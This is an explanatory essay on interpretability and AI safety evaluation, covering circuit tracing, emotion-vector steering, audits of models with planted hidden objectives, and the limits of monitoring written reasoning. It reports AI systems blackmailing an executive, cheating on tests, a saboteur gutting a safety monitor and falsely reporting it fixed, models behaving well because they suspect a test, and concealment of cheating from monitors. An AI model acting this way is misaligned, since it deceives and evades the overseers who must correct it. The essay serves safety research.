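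For each prompt, the researchers then add correction terms for the remaining errors and keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. The two models then produce identical outputs, though possibly in different ways. The result is a graph of which features influenced which others. It is far too large to read, so the researchers prune it. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. Finally, they test the graph's predictions by changing the corresponding features in the original model.

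Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model, using 30 million features. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento".

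The swap is stronger evidence than the suppression, because damage to almost any part of a model can spoil an answer, but few changes would produce the capital of the state the experimenters had inserted. However, the graph also showed a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step explanation through "Texas" is only part of the mechanism.

In another case, the model wrote a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began that line. Suppressing them there while activating a feature for "green" changed which word was likely to end the line, and the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model did not choose the rhyme in advance or the transcoder had no feature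 for it.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and each covers only a small fraction of what the model computed. The graphs also could not show why a head attended to one word and not another, because the method held the attention patterns fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added that explanation in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

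### Steering with emotion vectors

Interventions can also affect behaviour that matters directly for safety. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

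They then steered the model in a test where it acts as a company's email assistant. The model learns from the emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The vectors they added were 5 per cent as long as the model's average activation vector.

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
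| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The effect was similar on seven programming tasks whose tests were impossible to pass honestly. The model cheated in about 5 per cent of runs with strong steering away from "desperate" and in about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it. In some of these runs the text showed no sign of desperation, so someone who read only the transcript would have missed the influence.

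The increases are better evidence of a specific role than the decreases. Steering towards "happy" or "sad" also lowered the blackmail rate, so steering in many different directions may disrupt the behaviour, but far fewer directions would probably triple the rate. Runs without steering also provide some evidence, as the "desperate" vector was more active in versions of the scenario where the model blackmailed more often, although there were only six versions.

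The choice of measurement matters. With strong steering away from "calm", the model often stopped blackmailing the executive and instead emailed the whole company about the affair. The email doesn't count as blackmail, so the measured blackmail rate could fall while the behaviour got worse.

The blackmail tests used an earlier snapshot of the model, because the released version recognised the scenario as a test too often to attempt blackmail. Steering with emotion vectors also changes behaviour in models other than Claude. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this effect in open models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Steering sometimes also made these models unexpectedly produce words in another language.

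### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

An intervention can change the output by a route that the network does not normally use, as Makelov and colleagues demonstrated in *Is this the subspace you are looking for?* (2024).

Suppose a network has three internal values, r, c and d, and its output is y = r + 2d. When the right answer is Mary, r = c = 1, and when it is John, r = c = −1. The value d is always 0, so in practice y = r. The value c carries information about the right answer, but the output does not depend on it.

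An experimenter who doesn't know this patches the sum c + d and leaves the difference c − d alone. On a Mary prompt, the sum and the difference are both 1. The patch sets the sum to −1, its value on a John prompt. Since the difference is still 1, c must be 0 and d must be −1. The output becomes 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, the answer for John.

The experimenter would probably conclude that the network stores the name in c + d. In normal use, however, neither c nor d affects the answer, because the output does not depend on c, and d is inactive. The patch transferred information from c to d. Replacing both c and d with their values from the John prompt would have exposed the mistake, because d would have stayed at 0 and y at 1.

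The danger is therefore greatest with steering and changes to individual features, which alter a selected direction within a component and leave the rest alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a controlled change supports a claim about the effects of that change, but that explaining the unmodified model takes further evidence. The first claim may be enough for controlling a model. A vector that reliably prevents blackmail would be useful even if the model does not normally use that direction.

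### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

Explanations built from sparse autoencoders also assume that the features are real parts of the model's computation. Leask and colleagues tested this in *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (2025) by training autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserting features from a larger one into a smaller one. Lin and Liu (2026) report in *Position* that about a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one. Many of the larger one's features could also be broken down into combinations of simpler features.

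The list of features therefore depends partly on a number the researcher chose. Lin and Liu go further and argue that if there is no single correct list, attributing behaviour to individual features is unjustified. That seems too strong. Replacing "Texas" with "California" made Claude answer "Sacramento", and using a different autoencoder would not change that result. But a different autoencoder might split "Texas" into several features or merge it with another feature, so the experiment gives little support to the claim that "Texas" is a basic unit of the model.

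Feature labels need similar caution. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a comparison in which autoencoders scored about as well on some interpretability measures when applied to randomised networks as when applied to trained ones. A high score on those measures therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Simpler methods also sometimes give better control. In a test of steering a model's output language, a vector made by subtracting averages scored 84.5 and one based on autoencoder features scored 42.3, though the two methods also acted on different layers.

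### Why patching one place at a time can miss interactions

Researchers often measure each attention head's effect separately and then combine the results to explain a circuit. This assumes that a head's effect stays the same when other heads change. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) examined the conditions under which patching one site at a time could reveal that this assumption is false.

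Take two heads with outputs a and b. Normally both are 0, and b copies a. Here are two possible formulas for the network's output:

- y = a + b
- y = a + b + a(b − a)

If we patch a to 1, b also becomes 1, and both formulas give 2. If we patch b to 1, a stays at 0, and both give 1. No patch to one head can distinguish them, because the extra term is 0 whenever b equals a or a is 0. But if we set a to 1 and hold b at 0, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 0.

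Kadu and colleagues calculated how much this kind of experiment can miss if the output is a cubic polynomial, which contains products of up to three values. With two sites, the polynomial has 10 coefficients. Patching one site moves the network along a line, and four numbers determine a cubic on that line. The two lines share the unpatched state, so they determine 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 numbers in total. The other three degrees of freedom, or 30 per cent, remain undetermined however many patches the researcher tries. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients and the lines determine only 16 numbers, so 71.4 per cent remain undetermined.

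These percentages assume idealised connections, in which one site's output is a constant plus a multiple of another's. Real connections are nonlinear, which makes patching one site more informative. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger models, patching one site never left any of the cubic possibilities completely undetermined, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible when the researchers patched both sites together than when they patched only one.

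They also proposed a direct test, which is to measure the effect of changing the second head while the first is intact, and again after changing the first. In the max(a, b) network, ablating b has no effect while a is intact but lowers y by 1 once a is ablated, so the effect changes by the whole output. The test requires holding the second head's output fixed while changing the first, which ordinary patching does not do.

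Kadu and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit using an S-Inhibition head as the first head and a Name Mover as the second. In the median run, the Name Mover's effect changed by an average of only 2.62 per cent of its typical size across the states tested. The largest change within a run was typically 17.4 per cent. In a replication on 24 new prompts, the changes were again within the limits the researchers had set in advance. They still describe the result as exploratory, because numerical noise prevented a planned comparison with heads outside the circuit.

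This is good evidence that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively at the end of the network. It does not test the S-Inhibition heads' main role in the circuit, which is to change what the Name Movers output, because the experimenters fixed that output. It also does not cover the backup heads, whose behaviour changes a lot when the Name Movers are removed.

### Identification assumptions and the claims they support

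An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an experiment's result to support a particular causal conclusion. Lin and Liu list three for patching: the circuit must include all the routes that matter, the patch must not activate a dormant route, and the measured quantity must capture the behaviour of interest. They argue that researchers often report a good score, such as high faithfulness, as if it showed that these conditions hold.

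Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of 30 interpretability papers. The people who classified those papers saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so this is weak evidence about the main texts. A separate audit of ten papers did include the main texts. None of the ten had such a section, but six discussed the assumptions in part. Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately, so the sample may not be typical.

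A paper can also test its assumptions without having a section that lists them. Wang and colleagues' paper uses two parallel circuits as its main example of an incomplete explanation, although Lin and Liu write that it never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways. It also reports the backup heads and the failed completeness test. Lin and Liu are right to ask for a list of assumptions, because it would have made it easier for later readers to see what those results meant.

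These experiments can support the claim that a component has a causal role in a particular model, on particular inputs, under stated assumptions. For the indirect-object circuit, the claim is that the 26 heads preserve 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference on sentences from the 15 templates when the other heads' outputs are replaced with averages. To conclude that the model normally uses these heads to choose the name, we must also assume that the averages do not create an artificial mechanism and that the circuit omits no important route. The completeness test gives reason to doubt the second assumption. For the emotion vectors, the claim is that adding the "desperate" vector at a stated strength raised the blackmail rate from 22 to 72 per cent in one scenario, in one snapshot of one model.

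An incomplete mechanism can still suggest where to look for failures. The indirect-object circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the other name, such as "Mary had a good day". The share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the share was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. They found that the S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account of the original sentences does not explain.

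## Whether experiments can show that a dangerous disposition is absent

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. A model that would sabotage safety research given a good opportunity has that disposition even if the opportunity has never come up. Before releasing a model, a developer would like to claim that it has no such disposition. Nobody has written a specification of sabotage that a verifier could use, so the evidence for this claim comes from searches that found nothing.

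### The argument from a failed search

If the model had the disposition, the search would probably have found it. The search found nothing, so the model probably does not have the disposition.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance, before the search, that a model has the disposition, and that the search detects it in 75 per cent of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the disposition and 900 do not. The search detects it in 75 of the 100 and clears the other 25, along with all 900 models without it. Of the 925 models cleared, 25, or 2.7 per cent, have the disposition.

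In general, if p is the initial probability, d the chance of detection and f the chance of a false alarm, the probability that remains after a clean search is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

False alarms barely change the probability that a model is dangerous after a clean search. With f at 20 per cent, that probability rises only from 2.7 to 3.4 per cent. False alarms do more to weaken an alarm as evidence of danger, because the search would then flag 180 harmless models along with the 75 dangerous ones. A developer who has explained away many false alarms may also explain away a real one.

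The result depends heavily on the initial probability, p. Someone who starts at 50 per cent is still at 20 per cent after the same clean search, while someone who starts at 1 per cent ends at 0.25 per cent. Nobody has a long record of similar models from which to estimate p. Researchers can at least try to measure the detection chance, but it has to be very high to support a strong conclusion. Lowering the probability from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent requires a search that detects the disposition 99.1 per cent of the time when it is present.

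The 3/n bound does not give a value for d, because it limits how often one model fails, whereas d is the share of models that the search would expose among those that have the disposition.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

To measure d, researchers need models that they know have the disposition, so they train models to have it. In the best-known experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training. The model first learned from invented documents that these graders had about 50 strange biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate and answers that end with film recommendations. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. It also exploited biases that were not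 covered in this further training, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective and not just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective by using sparse autoencoders, trying to provoke the behaviour and searching the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

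A figure like 75 per cent comes from three successes out of four, which is a very small sample. If each team's true chance of success were only 25 per cent, three or more would still succeed about 5 per cent of the time. With d at 25 per cent, a clean search leaves a 7.7 per cent chance that the disposition is present, instead of 2.7 per cent. Access to the training data may also have helped the teams more than it would in a real case, because the data would not include documents describing an objective that nobody planted.

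Small changes in the model being tested can also defeat a method. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Marks and colleagues had found two prompting tricks that still got some information out of their model. Having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply worked in 1.2 per cent of samples, and having it continue a description of "the assistant" worked in 11.4 per cent. Both tricks worked on the new model before the last stage of training, which taught concealment, but almost never worked afterwards. Automated interrogation also failed, even when the interrogator was given the objective in advance.

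*AuditBench* offers a much larger sample, of 56 models. To make them, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught some models the behaviour through example conversations and others through documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other. An AI investigator questioned each model and then named ten behaviours it might have. The attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

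The table applies the formula to some of the results, with an initial probability of 10 per cent and no false alarms.

| Search | Detection | Left after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| *AuditBench*, best tool on the easiest models | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Human teams in the audit by Marks and colleagues | 75% | 2.7% |
| *AuditBench*, best tool on all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| *AuditBench*, ordinary conversation on all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
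| *AuditBench*, average tool on the hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% |

The behaviour was easiest to find in models that had learned it from documents, and hardest in models that had learned it from conversations and then had the more effective concealment training. A developer with a new model does not know which of these cases applies. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer models would probably do better. On the other hand, allowing the investigator ten guesses is generous, and the benchmark does not measure false alarms because every model in it has a trained-in behaviour to find.

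In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. When asked to repair a crashing program that watched for dangerous AI behaviour, one saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported the problem fixed. An automated tool called Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Bowman, who reviews real Anthropic models before release, then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

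Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were hard to find among thousands of conversations, many of which showed other erratic misbehaviour. Bowman found these examples by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Three saboteurs is again a small sample, and an audit with a 37 per cent chance of detecting each one would catch all three about one time in twenty. Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide from an audit, so the result supports a claim only about overt sabotage.

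### Whether planted dispositions resemble real ones

All of these detection rates are for planted dispositions, but the claim of absence concerns dispositions that ordinary training might produce by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted ones may be easier to find. Training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a disposition that develops over a whole training run may be spread more widely. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some programming tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

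An accidental disposition could also be easier to detect than those in the *AuditBench* models, which were trained not to confess, because it might come with no concealment at all.

Whether a network learns to break safety rules when it is unlikely to be caught depends partly on what training rewards. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the agent gains 10 points for completing the task and loses 20 for getting caught. Breaking the rule raises its chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent, a gain of 4 points on average. If the monitor catches 30 per cent of violations, the expected penalty is 6 points, so the agent scores higher on average by following the rule. If the agent finds a kind of violation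 that the monitor catches only 10 per cent of the time, the expected penalty falls to 2 points. Breaking the rule then scores higher on average, and training reinforces the violations that the monitor misses.

Baum argues from incentives and does not show how often this happens. But if it happens at all, the dispositions that survive training are harder to detect than a random sample, and estimates of d based on planted dispositions are too high.

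Developers can cause the same problem by repeating an audit. Suppose that whenever an audit finds the disposition, the developer trains the model further and audits it again, but the training only teaches the model to hide the disposition. Every dangerous model eventually passes. A clean final result then leaves the probability that the model is dangerous at its initial 10 per cent, even though each audit detects 75 per cent of the dangerous models that have not yet learned to hide the disposition.

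### Models that recognise a test

The argument from a failed search also assumes that the model behaves during the search as it would in use. In one of the conversations that Treutlein and colleagues published, a supposed employee ordered a saboteur model to release another AI model without authorisation. In its written reasoning, the saboteur referred to its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the situation was a test. It reasoned that if it was, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It also found that the authority the employee claimed did not exist, and it refused, which would have looked like good behaviour to anyone who had not read the reasoning.

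A more realistic test may avoid this problem, but a capable model may still recognise it as a test. Researchers can instead look for the model's internal representation of being tested, steer the model away from it and run the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and saw somewhat more misbehaviour in some of the tests, according to the system card (the safety report published with a model). Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better for this than more complex methods.

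If a model misbehaves more after being steered not to recognise a test, recognising the test may have been making it behave well. Alternatively, the added vector may have changed its behaviour by a route that the model does not normally use. Steering with unrelated vectors of the same size helps to distinguish these explanations. If the model still behaves well, the steering may have failed to remove its recognition of the test, even if it no longer mentions the test.

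Newer system cards give reasons to doubt that a model is unaware of being graded just because it never mentions it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on whether they were easy to cheat in. Steering it away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

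### Written reasoning as evidence

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and monitoring that reasoning can make detection much more likely. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI looked for cases where a model ended its tests early so that it seemed to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60 per cent of cases, while one also given the reasoning caught 95 per cent.

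However, a model's written reasoning is not a complete record of what influenced its answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete record of its cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, in which training put pressure on the written reasoning as well as on the answers. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, while features of solutions that indicate cheating became 26 per cent more common.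 The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

An auditor who counted mentions of cheating would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. If the number of cheating solutions also rose by 26 per cent, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It also means a reasoning monitor's chance of detecting cheating depends on how the developer trained the model, so a detection rate measured on one model may not hold for the next.

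### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Some dispositions don't show in ordinary behaviour. A model that tries to do what its users want acts the same as one that tries to please its grader, as long as the grader rewards what users want, so more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished them by changing the model's beliefs. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and had no safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy learned from thousands of invented documents that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

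| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The two copies of a snapshot differed only in the documents they had seen, so the documents caused the difference in behaviour, which grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. The 87 per cent was also close to the late snapshot's rate before it had seen any documents. Most of the change therefore came from the model becoming honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly no longer did.

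Højmark and colleagues had two good reasons for this design. First, when they stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models recognised a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred. Second, a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, so a change in its behaviour could still be an attempt to serve users. Setting the two preferences against each other rules out that explanation.

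They also checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. These dispositions were again planted, but the experiment on the o3 snapshots is one of the few to measure a disposition that ordinary training produced.

The results apply to the tasks tested and to snapshots without safety training, not to the o3 that OpenAI released. A large difference between the copies is more informative than a small one. If both copies had kept their promise equally often, the model might have been indifferent to the grader, or the documents might not have changed what it believed during the task. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall the new facts in some environments. Anyone who uses this method to argue that a disposition is absent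 therefore has to show that the model held the new belief during the task.

### Nanda's argument and the case for several checks

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability is not a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, though he used to think it was. Looking inside a model seems to offer a way round deception because a deceptive model can write whatever its auditors want to read, but would find it much harder to fake its activations. However, the methods make errors, researchers have no correct explanation to compare their own with, and someone who finds no circuit for deception may have missed it.

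This last problem led readers of Nanda's essay to debate how much of a model researchers would have to understand. One suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part, leaving out the rest and any deception in it. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain. The "understood" part may also contain more than its labels suggest, since the exact values of an autoencoder's features can carry information that no label describes.

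Nanda thinks behavioural tests have equally serious problems, but he does not conclude that either kind of evidence is useless. He recommends combining many imperfect methods, and values interpretability as a source of "de-correlated signal", meaning it may catch what other methods miss. He roughly defines high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

If the checks are independent, combining them works remarkably well. Two checks that each miss 25 per cent of dangerous models together miss 6.3 per cent, and five miss only 0.1 per cent, which would reach that level of detection. (With a 10 per cent false-alarm rate for each check, though, five checks would flag 41 per cent of harmless models.)

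Now suppose a fifth of dangerous models hide so well that every check misses them, and that each check catches 93.75 per cent of the others. Each check still detects 75 per cent overall, so someone who measured the checks one at a time would see no difference.

| Number of checks, all clean | Probability left if misses are independent | Probability left if a fifth evade every check |
|---|---|---|
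| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 2.2% |

After the second check, further ones add almost nothing, because the remaining risk comes from models that no check can catch.

The audits show both patterns. In *AuditBench*, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare through ordinary conversation in 60 of 64 attempts, but found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it found the first in 37 attempts and the second in 41. Running the two searches separately would therefore probably catch more than running either alone. But on the hardest models, nine of twelve tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. In the replication of the hidden-objective audit, the interrogation and both prompting tricks failed after a single stage of concealment training.

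Those three methods all rely on what the model says, which is what the concealment training targeted. Nanda hopes that this kind of training leaves more evidence in the activations, which interpretability methods can examine. The replication gives this some support, since one autoencoder feature was still active when the model exploited a grader's preference, even after the model had stopped confessing. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who did not know the secret might have overlooked it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run a blind audit, so they do not know whether the feature would have helped.

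## Guarantees that combine proof with measurement

Proofs about large networks are often too hard to find, and extending experimental results to untested inputs requires some justification. Some researchers therefore combine proof and experiment. They measure a quantity that would be too hard to calculate and prove what follows from it, or they work out how a network operates and use that to shorten a proof.

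### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new image classifier, g, from an ordinary one, f. To classify an image, g adds random noise to every pixel value, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It returns the label that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much an image can be altered before g's label for it can change.

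The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Let p be the probability that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy of x. If p is more than one half, g gives the same label to every image closer to x than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A normal variable is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99 per cent of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p at least 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

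Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A distance of 1.16 is enough to turn one pixel value from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour photograph, each value changes by less than 1/255.

The noisy copies of x form a cloud of points centred on x, and moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud by d. The proof assumes nothing about f except p, so the formula must hold even for the classifier with that p that would lose the most votes in the move. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, placed 2.33σ from x so that 99 per cent of the cloud lies on the near side. After the move, the boundary is 2.33σ − d from the cloud's centre, so the label keeps its majority until d reaches 2.33σ. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well. Since f might be this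 worst classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

The theorem holds for any f, however large, but nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p with 99.9 per cent confidence. If that limit was not above one half, the procedure abstained. The reasoning is the same as for the 3/n bound, but with stricter confidence. If all n copies receive the winning label, 1 − p is below about 6.9/n, so about 690 copies are enough to establish that p is at least 0.99. Even if all 100,000 copies receive that label, the radius is only 3.8σ.

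The step from p to R is therefore proved, but the lower limit for p comes from sampling. For each image, there is at most a 0.1 per cent chance that this limit is above the true p, in which case the stated radius may be too large.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 49 per cent, while the same classifier labelled 67 per cent of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 12 per cent. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

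Later versions do better by using a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators) to remove most of the noise before classifying the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that this gives a certified accuracy of 64.4 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4 per cent at a radius of 1, up from 49 and 37 per cent in 2019. These figures are for a noise level of σ = 0.5. At that level, the certified accuracy is zero at a radius of 2, because 10,000 votes cannot certify a radius above 1.6 even if they all agree. Raising σ to 1 increases the certified accuracy at a radius of 2 to 24 per cent but reduces it at a radius of 0.5 to 47.8 per cent, because the extra noise hides more of the image.

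Sun and colleagues therefore choose σ separately for each image. The theorem still applies if the choice stays the same everywhere within the radius, so they use a second round of smoothing to certify the choice and report the smaller of the two radii. They also checked the proofs in Lean. On ImageNet, their best version reaches 60.6 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 17 per cent at 2. A fixed σ of 0.5 does better at every radius they report from 0.5 to 1.5, so on these images the method mainly extends the range of radii that one classifier can cover.

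*LipNeXt* (2026) presents an alternative to smoothing that limits how fast a network's scores can change as the input changes. It needs no sampling and works for networks with billions of parameters. The paper argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because some certificates may be false and each image takes thousands of runs. The thousands of runs are hard to avoid, but the first objection is weaker than it looks, because reducing the permitted chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of unanimous votes needed.

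The program that people would use also differs from g because it takes a limited number of votes. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can push the vote close to a tie, and the program may then abstain. The certificate rules out a wrong label there, but abstaining can also be unsafe, for example when a car gets no label for a stop sign.

### Compact proofs

Smoothing does not use any information about how f works. But in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a network's mechanism to shorten a proof about that network.

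Small transformers with one layer, a single attention head and no MLPs were trained to output the largest of K whole numbers, each between 0 and 63. For K = 4 there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can check a model's answer on every one. This brute-force proof showed that 151 models, trained from different random seeds, were right on 99.92 per cent of lists on average. For lists of ten numbers, the same proof would have to cover about 10¹⁸ cases.

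Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value. The head copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

This shortens the proof in two ways. First, an attention head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so if the model is right on the lists 50, 12, 12, 30 and 50, 7, 7, 30, and on a few similar ones, it must also be right on 50, 12, 7, 30. The proof needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. Second, numbers far below the maximum receive almost no attention, so the proof can treat them as a group and check only the worst case for the group.

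Each proof consists of a theorem and a calculation. The theorem is that, for any model with this architecture, the result of the calculation never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Running the calculation on a particular model's weights gives a proved lower bound on that model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the table shows some of them for K = 4.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
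|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also use the cheapest approximations of two matrices | 2 million | 28.3% |

Every row uses the same models, so the percentages fall because the proofs get weaker. The cruder way of adding bounds treats two terms separately even though they share a quantity. The same flaw spoiled the first proof done by hand about ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

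The percentages fall because a proof has to allow for the worst values that the unexplained parts of the network could take, whereas mean ablation would use their average values. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case treatment a pessimal ablation.

These worst cases build up quickly. Suppose a calculation contains 100 unrelated errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. Their total is typically about 0.1, but a proof that can't rule out their all having the same sign must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced three weight matrices with simple approximations and then multiplied them. The real error in the product was small, but the limit they could prove was orders of magnitude larger, so the resulting accuracy bound was useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't reach the worst case. If so, the problem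 will get worse with every layer.

Among proofs of similar length, the bound was generally tighter for models whose attention fitted the simple description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) builds on this and presents compact proofs as a way to score any causal explanation of a network. A program takes the weights and the explanation and produces a proved bound. A better explanation should give a higher bound for less computation.

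So far this has been demonstrated only on a very simple task. Gross and colleagues checked it on 604 more models with other values of K but did not try networks with MLPs. They say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the models.

### Heuristic arguments

Another response to the build-up of errors is to stop requiring guarantees to cover the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, describes its aim as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It works on heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from a network's structure by assuming that its parts are unrelated until someone finds a connection between them.

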